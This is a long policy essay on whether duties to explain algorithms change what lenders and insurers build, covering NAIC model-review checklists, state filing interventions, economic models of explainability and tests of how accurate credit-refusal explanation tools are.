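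| | GLM | Tree-based model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The equation, the link function and the assumed distribution of errors | The number and depth of the trees, the learning rate and a diagram of the first tree | The layers, the activation function and the training settings |
| Effect of each input | A coefficient for each level of each variable | At least one plot for every variable, with comments on why the relationship is reasonable | Shapley plots, or for image models, pictures highlighting the areas that drove the result |
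| Why each variable would plausibly affect risk | Required | Required | Not listed |

Reviewers can read a GLM's coefficients directly, but for tree-based models they mostly see post hoc explanations. They can also request enough documentation to reproduce every prediction a tree-based model makes. The NAIC therefore accepts complex models and asks for different documents about them. Insurers that use neural networks, the hardest of these models to interpret, don't even have to explain why each variable would affect risk.

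Insurers strongly disliked that requirement. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, asked NAIC to remove it from the GLM checklist. NAMIC argued that insurers select variables because they correlate with losses, and that asking for a rationale makes the analysis subjective. Five people commented on this objection in the margin of the revised checklist, and all who gave a view wanted to keep the requirement.

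A modeller who has to write down a reason for every variable may drop one that predicts well but makes no sense. The NAIC's appendix gives the example of crime data in a model of wind damage. However, a determined modeller could find a plausible story for most variables, and the requirement would then change only the paperwork. She might argue, for example, that high-crime areas have older, poorly maintained roofs.

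The checklists could show how often modellers drop variables, because reviewers can ask an insurer to list the variables it considered and later removed. FinRegLab found that lenders generally don't document such variables. Insurers may have to document them, although the public will rarely see the lists.

### What NAIC's reviewers may and may not do

The NAIC employs a small team that reviews models for states that ask. According to a June 2025 draft of the manual, NAIC (2025), the state collects the documents from the insurer and the team writes a technical report at no charge. The state then decides whether the model complies with state law.

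The team may not exercise regulatory authority, write objections to the insurer or recommend that a state accept or reject a model or any variable in it. It also does not separately analyze whether the model's results correlate with characteristics that insurers may not use, such as race. An insurer therefore has no reason to respond to the team's concern until a state adopts it, so the team influences design only indirectly.

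Many regulators can still read the same report, because NAIC stores the reports in a database open to every state that has signed its agreement. Under the draft, the team would mostly review the 20 largest insurance groups and vendors operating in ten or more states. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), another trade group, objected that size is a poor guide to risk, since large companies can often afford better modellers. The draft allows exceptions, such as for a smaller company's innovative model.

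Insurers do not see the reports. According to the NAIC, Allstate asked for copies because the feedback could help it modify future filings. If the team thinks a relationship in Allstate's model looks unreasonable and the state doesn't tell Allstate, the company may keep that relationship in its next model.

### Filings that changed, and filings that only grew

Few insurers mentioned machine learning in their filings five years ago. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) searched US property and casualty filings from 2019 to 2021 for three terms. "XGBoost" appeared 15 times, and "k-nearest neighbors", a method that classifies a property by comparing it with similar ones, appeared three times. Regulators approved the filings of the few insurers that used these methods.

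These counts are a rough guide to what insurers were using even then. S&P noted that some companies might have filed more sophisticated techniques confidentially, and it left out neural networks because the term produced too many false matches. Ohio, for instance, asks every insurer what type of model it used and gives neural networks as an example.

Regulators in three states questioned the new models. GEICO, a large car insurer, had filed a random forest with 800 trees. Illinois asked whether a GLM fitted to the forest's predictions could replicate its results, so that GEICO would not have to supply every tree. Nevada asked American Family how important each variable was in its random forest, and Montana asked XL Specialty for Shapley plots. All three regulators were asking for a different description of a model the insurer had already built. The GLM in Illinois would have imitated the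 forest for the reviewer, and GEICO could have kept using the forest to set prices.

A simple price formula can also rely on a complex model. Root, a car insurer that tracks how people drive, used a random forest to develop its factors for drivers. The 2025 checklist mentions a similar arrangement, in which a tree-based model sorts policies into tiers and the insurer works out a factor for each tier. If a driver's tier has a factor of 1.2, she can easily see that it adds 20% to her premium, but she would have to follow hundreds of trees to see why the model put her in that tier. An outsider who saw only the formula would wrongly conclude that the insurer had kept its model simple.

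The clearest change came in Pennsylvania in late 2025. Michael McKenney, who represents the state on the task force, described an insurer that wanted a separate rate for customers whose rating territory was "unknown". That rate was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for known territories. The state did not approve the filing, and the insurer removed the unknown class after the state raised the issue three times.

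McKenney argued for something close to a duty to explain. If an insurer charges two customers different rates, he said, it should be able to point to a difference between them. But many insurers buy data from vendors and put a customer in the unknown class when the vendor returns nothing. Sometimes this happens because a name was misspelled or the vendor's system was down. In another Pennsylvania filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of the policies, and the insurer still proposed to use the score.

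Even a factor of 1.00 can penalise customers in the unknown class. Suppose a vendor has driving scores for half of an insurer's customers. The scored customers' factors average 0.80, and everyone else gets 1.00. The average across all customers is 0.90, so the insurer raises its base rate by 11% to collect the same total premium. A customer without a score who used to pay $1,000 now pays $1,111, although the insurer has learned nothing about her. Pennsylvania recommends giving such customers the average factor for those with scores instead. In this example, her factor would be 0.80, the base rate would rise by 25%, and she would still pay $1,000.

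Removing the unknown territory counts as an effect on design because the insurer launched a different pricing plan from the one it had proposed. The effect was small, since McKenney described the removal of one class and no change to the algorithm. The filing revealed the problem, but the state could object because the law prohibits unfair discrimination. Without that law, a duty to explain might only have led the insurer to describe the unknown class better.

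Other interventions change prices without necessarily changing the model. Regulators can cut a proposed increase from 20% to 10%, for instance, and leave every relationship in the model as it was. NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026) records a complaint from Gennady Stolyarov, Nevada's representative, that some large insurers had proposed bigger increases in Nevada than in California after a catastrophe model showed that wildfire rates needed to rise. He said Nevada's wildfire risk was 100 to 1,000 times lower than California's. Nevada's regulators have reduced proposed increases, and he said they estimated substantial savings for consumers.

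### Trade secrets and delay

Filings generally become public once final, according to *U.S. Rate Filings 101*, an article by Guidewire, which sells software to insurers. Insurers can ask to keep parts confidential, but some states refuse. In those states, an insurer with its own credit-scoring method may file a more generic score so that competitors cannot copy its method and use it elsewhere.

This would change the system, though probably not in a way legislators wanted. The insurer would choose the generic score because its own was too valuable to disclose, even if it could explain both equally well. Its customers might get less accurate prices as a result. Guidewire describes this as an option for insurers, which is weaker evidence than a dated filing, but it suggests that who sees an explanation can matter as much as what it contains.

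NAMIC worried that information might leak through NAIC's shared database. It wanted the manual to list every participating state and its legal authority to share information, and it asked whether anyone would audit access. NAIC does not publish the list of states, though each state may say that it has signed. NAIC's standard agreement limits the use of filing material and commits NAIC to resist outside demands for confidential information, but NAIC may comply if a court orders disclosure.

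Insurers also complain of delay. NAMIC's members said NAIC's reviews were generally slower than the states' own, despite a commitment to finish within 30 days. They feared that the draft's limit of two initial reviews a month for each state would hold up filings. But the draft also reserved at least four places a month for states with short legal deadlines. NAIC expected to save time by requiring complete documents at the start, which it said would remove one report from each filing.

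Regulators took substantially longer to approve home insurance filings in 2024 than in 2010, according to *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market*, a press release from the Insurance Research Council, an industry research body. The gap between the rate increases insurers requested and those regulators approved also widened. The underlying study compares regulatory systems, so it can't show whether complex models take longer to approve than simple ones. If they do, insurers would have a reason to avoid complex models, even ones they could explain well.

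The way the NAIC classifies models could have a similar effect. The NAIC treats an updated model as a "refresh" only if the insurer keeps the same data sources, variables and modelling assumptions, including the type of model. An insurer that updates its GLM with recent claims can file a refresh, but one that replaces it with gradient-boosted trees has to file a new model. If regulators ask for less supporting information for a refresh, as the draft manual envisaged, insurers have a reason to keep the type of model they already use.

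APCIA argued that parts of the tree checklist made little sense. An insurer using a GLM can show that its factor for young drivers is rising from 1.4 to 1.5. With an ensemble of hundreds or thousands of trees, no tree in the new model corresponds to any tree in the old one, so there is no pair of factors to compare. APCIA could not see what regulators would do with such long documentation. It also found the checklists too prescriptive about statistical tests.

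NAIC staff accepted some of the criticism. Under the revised GLM checklist, insurers can choose among five ways to show that a variable is statistically significant. They also provide credentials for only the lead modeller and the reviewing actuary, not the whole team. These changes make filings easier to prepare, but they give insurers little reason to build a different model.

Some state legislators want less review. In July 2026 their association, NCOIL (2026), re-adopted a model law that would let insurers use new rates for personal insurance before filing them, and would exempt commercial insurance from filing. If a few states adopted it, researchers could compare insurers' pricing models there before and after the change.

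### Whether filing keeps pricing models simple

Most pricing models for car and home insurance were generalized linear models (GLMs) in 2020, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The 2025 checklists repeat that statement almost word for word, so they add no new evidence that it is still true. Even if it is, insurers may use GLMs for reasons other than having to file their models with regulators.

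One test is to compare pricing with other work that insurers do not have to file in the same way. In 2023, NAIC reported on a survey of 194 home insurers about their use of AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* gives the results:

| Function | Home insurers using AI |
|---|---|
| Claims | 54% |
| Underwriting | 47% |
| Marketing | 47% |
| Fraud detection | 42% |
| Rating | 35% |
| Loss prevention | 14% |

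According to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the home survey, unlike the later health insurance survey, did not include GLMs, so its figure for rating refers to more complex methods. That figure is 19 percentage points below the one for claims, as one would expect if filing discouraged complexity. But insurers also use AI in claims for tasks where a GLM would be little use, such as reading photographs of damage. Underwriting is a better comparison because it also involves predicting a customer's risk, often from the same data. The gap between rating and underwriting is 12 points, but regulators oversee underwriting too, so this comparison may understate the effect of review.

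Loss prevention does not fit the theory that filing discourages insurers from using AI. Insurers don't file loss-prevention systems as they file rates, yet only 14% used AI for them. Demand, data and cost clearly have a large effect on adoption. Filing also had not kept complex methods out of rating, since more than a third of home insurers already used AI there.

Home insurers that were not using or exploring AI mainly said that they saw no compelling business reason to, were waiting for regulatory guidance, or lacked resources and expertise. Waiting for guidance is direct evidence that regulation slowed some companies. But the insurers were answering about AI in general, and those waiting for guidance may have wanted to know which rules would apply rather than doubted that they could explain a model. The NAIC has since issued checklists for tree-based models and neural networks, and a model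 bulletin on how insurers should govern AI. If uncertainty about the rules was the obstacle, adoption in pricing should have risen since then.

In a survey that drew 193 responses, the NAIC asked car insurers whether they told consumers more about the data they used than the law required. The answers were almost unanimously "no" for most of their operations, according to *A Flurry of Algorithmic Activity at the NAIC 2022 Fall National Meeting*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. Car insurers therefore seem to explain little to customers unless a law makes them, but the answers concern disclosure, not the choice of model.

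Another way to test whether strict review keeps models simple is to compare states. If it does, insurers should use simpler models in Pennsylvania than in Illinois. However, a state's formal system is a poor measure of how closely it examines models. Illinois, Nevada and Montana all questioned random forests or asked for Shapley plots, yet according to NAIC's 2025 chart, none of them requires prior approval for the ordinary personal insurance they regulate. Stolyarov told the task force that regulators can act against unfair discrimination under any of the systems. Another regulator said that some states were catching problems while others lacked the staff.

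Insurers and regulators mostly report differences in prices between states. An APCIA representative told the task force in May 2026 that average rate increases in 2023 were about 1% lower in prior-approval states than in use-and-file states. This small difference may have other causes, such as storms or building costs, and it doesn't show whether the insurers raising rates used GLMs or trees.

Comparing states could also miss a real effect of strict review. An insurer that sells in 40 states may design one model to satisfy the strictest of them and use it everywhere. The comparison would then show no difference between states, even though strict review had shaped the model used in all of them. Insurers sometimes adapt a model to a particular state, as Guidewire's example of the generic credit score suggests, but this costs money and creates more versions to maintain.

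Comparing insurers that operate only in Wyoming with those that operate only in Pennsylvania would avoid this problem, though small local insurers may lack the data and staff for complex models whatever the rules. European insurers, which generally do not need approval for their prices, would offer a larger comparison, but they also differ from US insurers in their data, competition and discrimination law. Regulators could make a better comparison within the US using NAIC's database, which holds different states' reviews of insurers' models and is currently open only to regulators. They would need to count the types of model by state and year, and record which models changed after an objection.

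## What economic theory predicts and what explanation costs

Notices and filings show which models companies use, but seldom which ones they would have used without a duty to explain. Economists can study that question by specifying what a firm and a regulator each want, then working out what the firm would build under different rules. The answers depend heavily on the economists' assumptions, and on how much accuracy or profit a firm loses by building a model that people can understand.

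### A regulator who can read only a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess imagine a regulator who oversees a lender but can't follow its model. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but she also cares about something else, such as the gap in scores between racial groups. She can read only a summary, which approximates the lender's scores by adding up a few weighted inputs. Many different models can have the same summary.

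The regulator can choose between two policies. She can allow only models simple enough to read in full, which lets her dictate every weight, or she can allow any model whose summary has the weights she wants. Under the second policy, the lender adjusts the part of the model that shows up in the summary and keeps the rest as it wanted.

The economists illustrate this with two facts about an applicant: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which lets owners borrow against their house. Suppose the regulator can check only how the model treats past defaults. The lender would add 4 points to an applicant's score for a credit line, and the regulator would add 3. If the regulator insists on a simple model that uses past defaults alone, applicants with and without a line get the same score, which is 3 points from what she wants. If she allows the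 complex model, the gap is only 1 point. But if she believes that people with credit lines are risky in a recession and wants to subtract 2 points, the simple model is 2 points from her ideal and the complex one is 6 points from it, so she should insist on the simple model.

The general condition has the same form. Write f for the lender's preferred model, f* for the regulator's, and s for any weighted sum of the few inputs she can read. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator if and only if

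min E[(f − f* − s)²] < min E[(f* − s)²]

where E is the average over applicants and "min" means choosing the weights that fit best. In words, the disagreement between the two sides must be easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model. Simple models win when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when the ideal model is itself simple.

Sometimes the two sides disagree only about whom the model should serve. For example, a hospital might buy a screening tool from a vendor that trained it on different patients. A flexible enough model can predict well for every kind of patient, so it satisfies both sides without any oversight. A rule that forced the vendor to use a simple model would create a conflict, because a simple model can become more accurate for some patients only by becoming less accurate for others.

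These results assume that both sides penalise errors by their square and that the summary is an honest approximation, which real explanation tools don't always provide. They also assume that the regulator knows the applicant population as well as the lender does, which would be hard for an agency like the state insurance departments that had no actuaries in 2020.

### Aiming the explanation at the feared misconduct

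If the regulator can read only a few inputs, a general explainer shows her the ones that account for most of the variation in scores, which is what many existing tools try to do. A targeted explainer instead shows her the inputs that best account for the disagreement between the two sides. In the example above, a general explainer might report on past defaults, where the two sides agree. A targeted one would report on the credit line, and the regulator could then require 3 points instead of 4. If she fears a gap between racial groups, the most useful inputs are those that best predict a person's group, even if they predict default poorly.

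Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained gradient-boosted trees with 518 inputs on more than 200,000 of the records to predict who would repay over the next two years. The model did not use race or ethnicity, but the economists inferred it from names and addresses to measure the gap. They allowed five inputs each for the regulator's summary and the simple model. The imaginary lender approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

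| Model | Approval gap in favour of non-minority applicants (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Both overseen complex models had smaller gaps and smaller errors than either simple model. The targeted explainer almost eliminated the gap and was only slightly less accurate than the general one. The inputs selected for each explainer help show why. The general explainer concentrated on past missed payments and debts in collection. The targeted one also included people's average credit limits and whether they paid off their cards, which more closely reflect unequal access to credit.

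In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The economists assumed that one group of borrowers would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. Both explainers cut the model's error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156. The inputs that predict default in general also identify many of the people at risk in a recession, so aiming the explanation at that risk made little difference.

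The approvals in these tests are simulated, and everyone in the main sample had already obtained a card from a real lender. A more important limitation is the regulator's power in the theoretical model. She sets the weights in the summary, and the gap closes because the lender has to change its own model to match them. A US adverse-action notice describes a similar handful of inputs, but it doesn't let the applicant or anyone else set their weights.

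### What a one-sentence rule cost a retailer

A company could instead make its whole algorithm simple enough to say aloud. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Walter Zhang of the Wharton School estimates what that would have cost a retailer that mainly sold electronics. In 2003, before its December sales, the retailer mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. The retailer had about 150 facts about each customer's past purchases, and Zhang asked which customers it should have mailed.

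He wanted a rule that a salesperson could state in one sentence and that the company would follow exactly, with no hidden weights. He first turned the data into yes-or-no clauses, for example by splitting past November spending into zero, low and high. A rule could negate any clause and join clauses with "and", "or" or "one but not both". The number of possible rules grows quickly. With 50 variables split three ways, there are 243 million sentences of three clauses.

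Zhang therefore used a greedy search. The computer kept the most profitable single clause, then tried every way of adding a second, then a third. This requires only about 5,400 comparisons in the same example, though it can miss the best sentence overall. He could estimate the profit from any rule because the retailer had mailed the coupons at random. For each rule, he looked at the customers who happened to have been treated as the rule prescribed, whether or not that meant getting a coupon. He assumed a 45% profit margin and 37 cents for postage, and tested the rules on the fifth of customers he had kept out of the search.

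The search selected two kinds of customers for the mailing. One kind had bought many items over the previous two Christmases without spending heavily in spring. The other had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Rule for choosing customers | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Deep neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-clause sentence, found directly | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (many trees that estimate each customer's response to a coupon) | $2.78 |
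| Lasso (a linear model that drops weak inputs) | $2.70 |
| Three-clause sentence that imitates the neural network | $2.59 |
| Mail everyone | $2.42 |

The sentence earned 23 cents (7.5%) less than the neural network. It did slightly better than two other standard machine-learning methods, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the sentence had more than three clauses, its shortfall against the neural network was not significant either. The 7.5% is therefore an uncertain estimate, and it comes from one promotion at one company.

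The sentence and the neural network earned similar profits but chose quite different customers. Each would have mailed coupons to about 18% of customers, but only 6.3% would have received one under both. If a duty to explain had led the retailer to switch from the network to the sentence, most of the coupons would have gone to different customers, at a modest cost to the company.

Zhang also tried training a neural network first and then finding the sentence that best imitated it. That sentence earned 21 cents less than the one he found directly. Three clauses can't reproduce everything a neural network does, and a search for the closest copy uses them to match the network, including its errors, which may come from overfitting. A direct search uses whichever clauses earn the most. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, however, because the direct search used 80% of the customers, whereas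 Zhang had to split them for the imitation, using 40% to train the network and another 40% to find the sentence.

This matters for duties that apply before launch. A company that builds a complex model and simplifies it later could overestimate the cost of explanation by a factor of about two. If the company knows about the duty from the start, it can search directly for a good simple rule.

### When fuller explanations hurt customers

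Neither of these studies includes competitors. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two rival firms that choose whether to explain their decisions, then set product quality, and then set prices. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which style of explanation suits them. For example, one lender might list the reasons for a refusal, while the other tells applicants what they would have to change. The fuller the explanations are, the less their style matters to customers.

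Firms can lose from this because the difference in style protects them from price competition. Suppose a customer prefers lender A's style of explanation to lender B's, and with minimal explanations the difference is worth $30 to her. Lender A can then charge her up to $30 more for an equally good loan. If the law requires both lenders to explain 80% of each decision, the difference shrinks to $6, and with full explanations it disappears. Both lenders then have to compete on price, and their profits fall.

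Lower prices help customers as long as both firms survive. Customers lose in the 2022 model because a full mandate can push profits below zero and drive the firms out of the market. In some other cases, the model has no stable outcome under a full mandate. But mandatory explanations do at least as well as optional ones for total welfare if the regulator chooses the right level, which is sometimes less than full. A mandate adds nothing when customers care little about explanations or quality is cheap to provide, because both firms are willing to explain anyway.

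The model also shows how a rule about explanations could change a product indirectly. If explanations are optional and the two firms use different styles, the firm with the better product may start explaining its decisions and improve its product further. Its rival responds by cutting quality. Customers end up with different products even though neither firm has made its algorithm easier to read.

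Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations cost nothing and don't reduce accuracy, that every customer buys from one of the two firms, and that customers always prefer more explanation. They leave out the risk that customers will game the system or rivals will copy it. Explanations in the model are only a feature that customers like, and never reveal errors or discrimination. Including those benefits would make mandates look better.

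The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), includes accuracy in the model and judges policies by how well consumers do. It again finds that mandatory full explanations can hurt both consumers and firms, and that flexible policies do better than full transparency or no regulation. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four authors worked, describes the flexible policy as making explanations optional and letting firms differ in how much they explain. The 2022 version was more favourable to no rules. In a simplified variant with little room to vary price or quality, customers sometimes did better when explanations were unregulated.

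### When audits lead firms to hide

A firm may also avoid explanations because they would help a regulator catch it. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) considers a firm whose algorithm might harm the public without anyone intending it, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. The firm decides how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at preventing misconduct, while the regulator decides how often to audit.

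Explainability has two effects on the firm's costs. It makes problems cheaper for the firm to find and fix, but it may also make an audit more likely to succeed. The firm's expected fine is

(1 − p) × m × η × F

where p is the chance that the algorithm behaves properly, m is the chance of an audit, η is the chance that an audit detects misconduct, and F is the fine. Take a firm with a 20% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a possible fine of $10 million. If an audit of its opaque algorithm would detect misconduct 40% of the time, the expected fine is $400,000. If a more explainable algorithm raises the detection rate to 70%, the expected fine rises to $700,000. Explainability is worth the extra $300,000 only if it saves the firm more than that in compliance work, after the cost of providing it. If it doesn't, the firm may even pay to make its algorithm harder to understand.

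Audits encourage explainability when it greatly reduces the cost of compliance and does little to help auditors, but they discourage it when it mainly helps auditors. If the regulator can't detect any misconduct in the ordinary version of the technology, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that regulators in such cases consider a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all. They acknowledge that a standard would require someone to define and measure explainability.

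Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can increase or reduce their investment in explainability. A regulator who sees that a firm has invested in it may infer that the firm is also careful and audit it less, which rewards the investment. But she may audit explainable firms more, because she is more likely to catch their violations. Disclosure reduces explainability when fines are small and explainability helps auditors a great deal but saves the firm little compliance work. If explainability has no effect on how well audits work, disclosure always encourages it. The published version, *From black box to glass box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), retains this last result.

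The 2022 model assumes that the firm and the regulator both calculate correctly and that audits never find an innocent firm guilty. It also assumes that audits happen before the firm uses the algorithm widely, so it fits duties that apply before launch fairly well. It fits adverse-action notices less well, because those go to applicants, who can't impose fines.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

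Lambin and Raizonville assume that the most accurate algorithms are usually the hardest to explain. In 2022 Mohammadi and colleagues took the opposite view, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who by their summary argued in 2019 that this trade-off is a "myth". She found that when data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks or boosted trees, provided the data are properly prepared. Lenders and insurers mostly have structured data of this kind, such as tables of missed payments and past claims.

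The credit records in *Unpacking the Black Box* partly support her. The economists compared ten methods on the same borrowers, including these:

| Method | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, all inputs | 0.867 | 0.0934 |
| Neural network, all inputs (logistic version) | 0.864 | 0.0950 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.863 | 0.0955 |
| Linear regression, all inputs | 0.860 | 0.0959 |
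| Logistic regression on a commercial credit score alone | 0.843 | 0.1031 |

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logistic regression improved on the commercial score by about four-fifths as much as the boosted trees did.

The simple models in the main test seem to have done badly because they had so few inputs. Linear regression on all the inputs had an error less than 3% above that of the boosted trees, while the lender's simple model, which was also linear but had only five inputs, had an error 18% higher. Both five-input models did worse than the commercial credit score alone. That score condenses many facts into one number, so it isn't a fair example of a simple model, but the comparison shows that the regulator's simple option was weak. The economists also tried simple models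 and summaries with ten and twenty inputs, and still found that complex models with oversight did better.

This evidence can't settle the dispute, because Rudin's claim is about models that people can follow, and nobody can follow a regression with 518 inputs as they would a short scorecard. The main test goes from five inputs to 518, skipping the range where many real scorecards fall. In the Spanish test of consumer loans, making boosted trees easier to explain also reduced accuracy only slightly.

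A very short rule did well for Zhang's retailer. Zhang attributes this to customers responding to the coupon in fairly similar ways, and expects complex models to do better when responses vary more or when firms have more data. Rudin's view therefore seems most plausible for well-prepared tabular data with fairly simple relationships. Even there, a small loss of accuracy can be expensive for a large lender or harmful to the applicants it wrongly refuses.

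### When a duty should change what gets built

A profit-seeking firm will build a different model if ignoring the duty would cost more than complying with it. Zhang gives the example of a retailer with 10 million customers, for which the one-sentence rule would cost $2.3 million per promotion. He assumes a European data-protection fine of about $20 million and a 10% chance of enforcement, so the expected fine is $2 million and the firm would keep its black box. At a 12% chance, the expected fine would be $2.4 million and the firm would switch. But if the retailer ran a promotion every month, the rule would cost it $27.6 million a year, and even a guaranteed annual fine of $20 million would not make it switch.

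The example also assumes that the retailer has no cheaper way to comply. If EU law lets it keep the neural network and describe it better, even large fines should have little effect on design.

The power to reject a model should affect what gets built more than the explanation itself does. Insurers' filings should therefore change more models than lenders' notices do, especially where regulators must approve prices in advance. Pennsylvania's objection to the "unknown" territory worked like a targeted explainer, and regulators who ask about a particular harm should expect similarly narrow changes.

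The burden of proof should also matter. Lambin and Raizonville expect that firms would have much stronger reasons to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence. Insurers are already close to that position because they must support their rating factors with evidence, so an opaque model is a problem for the insurer as well as the reviewer. A lender may instead benefit from an opaque model if its examiner has to find the fault. If enforcement weakens, as the CFPB has said it will, lenders will have less reason either to explain their models or to obscure them, and will probably move towards whatever level of explainability suits them commercially.

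The accuracy firms lose by using readable models affects how much of this anyone could observe. If readable models predict almost as well as complex ones, many firms will choose them anyway, and the duty will change little. If they predict much worse, firms will look for ways around the duty or risk a fine. The largest effects on design should appear between these extremes, where the lost accuracy is enough to keep firms from choosing a readable model voluntarily but costs them less than the penalty for not using one.

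## Whether the explanations given are accurate

A duty to explain gives a firm a reason to change its model only if the firm can get into trouble for a wrong explanation. If nobody checks, a bank that doesn't know why its model refused an applicant can print "short credit history" on the notice and leave the model unchanged.

US credit rules require lenders to give accurate reasons, but FinRegLab notes that the rules set no metric or threshold for accuracy. According to its *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, did not specify how lenders should validate their explanation tools or how accurate the tools had to be. Lenders therefore mostly set their own standard.

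### Changing the inputs that an explanation names

The simplest test is to improve the input listed in the explanation and run the model again. If a notice lists high card balances as a reason, the predicted risk should fall when the tester enters lower balances. The tester needs access to the model but doesn't have to understand how it works.

The fall in risk needs a benchmark, because changing almost any input moves the score a little. One benchmark is the fall from changing randomly chosen inputs. A stricter one is the fall from changing the inputs most closely related to those in the explanation. For example, if the explanation lists 60-day delinquencies, changing them should lower the risk more than changing 90-day delinquencies does.

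In another test, the tester finds a second applicant who has nearly the same values as the refused applicant on the inputs that the explanation names, but who may differ in every other way. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used both tests in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Using US credit records from 2009 to 2017, they trained four models, ranging from a logistic regression with more than forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. They then took 3,000 credit-card applicants whom their XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies each used their own tools to name four inputs behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source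 tools.

Six of these nine tools used Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which approximates the real model with a small linear one for cases close to the applicant's. The table gives average results for LIME and for the four best Shapley tools on complex models.

| How the four inputs were chosen | Look-alikes approved: complex models | Refusals reversed by improving the inputs: complex models | Look-alikes approved: logistic regression | Refusals reversed by improving the inputs: logistic regression |
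|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, using only inputs that raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, LIME was barely better than chance, and improving the inputs it identified slightly raised the predicted risk on average. LIME did much better on logistic regression, perhaps because it relies on linear approximations. On logistic regression, it reversed more refusals than the Shapley tools but found worse look-alikes, so the two tests can rank the tools differently.

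The other two Shapley tools did worse because they picked the inputs with the largest effects in either direction, whereas the best four considered only inputs that had counted against the applicant. If a long credit history had greatly helped an applicant, a tool that ignores direction might give it as a reason for refusing her. On complex models, roughly a fifth of the look-alikes that these two tools found were approved.

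These results suggest that a stricter accuracy rule would change lenders' explanation software more than their models. The best tools worked about as well on complex models as on simple ones, so a lender that failed to meet the rule could switch tools and keep its neural network. A strict rule would be more likely to change the models if even the best tools failed on complex ones.

However, Blattner and colleagues could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so they could not confirm that any tool had found the most important inputs. The credit bureau also required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so they could not test how inputs are turned into the wording on a notice. The models were less refined than those lenders use. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, a bank with an interest in the findings.

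An accurate reason can also explain little. Even with the best tool, improving the four inputs it identified reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals, so an applicant may fix all four and be refused again. Some applicants were far above the 10% cut-off, and each input matters less when a model uses hundreds. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. For complex models, a few changes were often not enough.

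### Models that imitate the model

In 2026 FinRegLab advised lenders against the old practice of taking reasons from a proxy, a simpler model trained to imitate the real one, because a proxy cannot accurately measure how much each input matters in the real model.

A proxy can predict most scores well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a lender's model deducts 30 points for a missed payment, 10 for high card balances, and 60 for both together. A linear proxy has to deduct a fixed number of points for each. If all four combinations of the two facts are equally common, the best-fitting proxy deducts 40 for the missed payment and 20 for the balances. Suppose an applicant has high balances and a short credit history but no missed payment, and both models deduct 15 points for the short history. The real model deducts only 10 for her balances, so her short history is the main reason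 for her lower score, but the proxy deducts 20, which makes her balances look like the main reason. If she pays off her cards, she will gain 10 points, not the 20 the proxy implies.

The generalized linear model (GLM) that Illinois suggested for reviewing GEICO's random forest would also have been a proxy. It might have given the reviewer a fair picture of the forest overall, but it would have left out any interactions that a GLM cannot represent, and those might have been what the reviewer most needed to examine.

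FinRegLab's framework describes a test, adapted from the 2023 study, of the reasons lenders give for refusing applicants. The lender replaces every input behind one reason for a refusal with the values of a randomly chosen good applicant. It then checks whether the refused applicant's score improves and whether that reason drops down her list. Changing related inputs together is more realistic than changing one at a time, since few people have 90-day delinquencies but no 30-day ones.

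In FinRegLab's example, four delinquency inputs contribute 0.7 to an applicant's result, compared with 0.2 for credit utilisation and 0.1 each for her unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. After the lender swaps the delinquency inputs, delinquencies contribute nothing and utilisation becomes the main reason. The lender can also swap the inputs behind reasons that were not in the notice. If one of those swaps helps her more, the notice has probably left out an important reason.

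The change in score is stronger evidence than the new list of reasons, because it comes from the model. The list comes from the explainer that the lender is testing, so an explainer with a consistent fault could pass that part of the test. Firms can also make explainers mislead on purpose, so examiners have good reason to test the model themselves.

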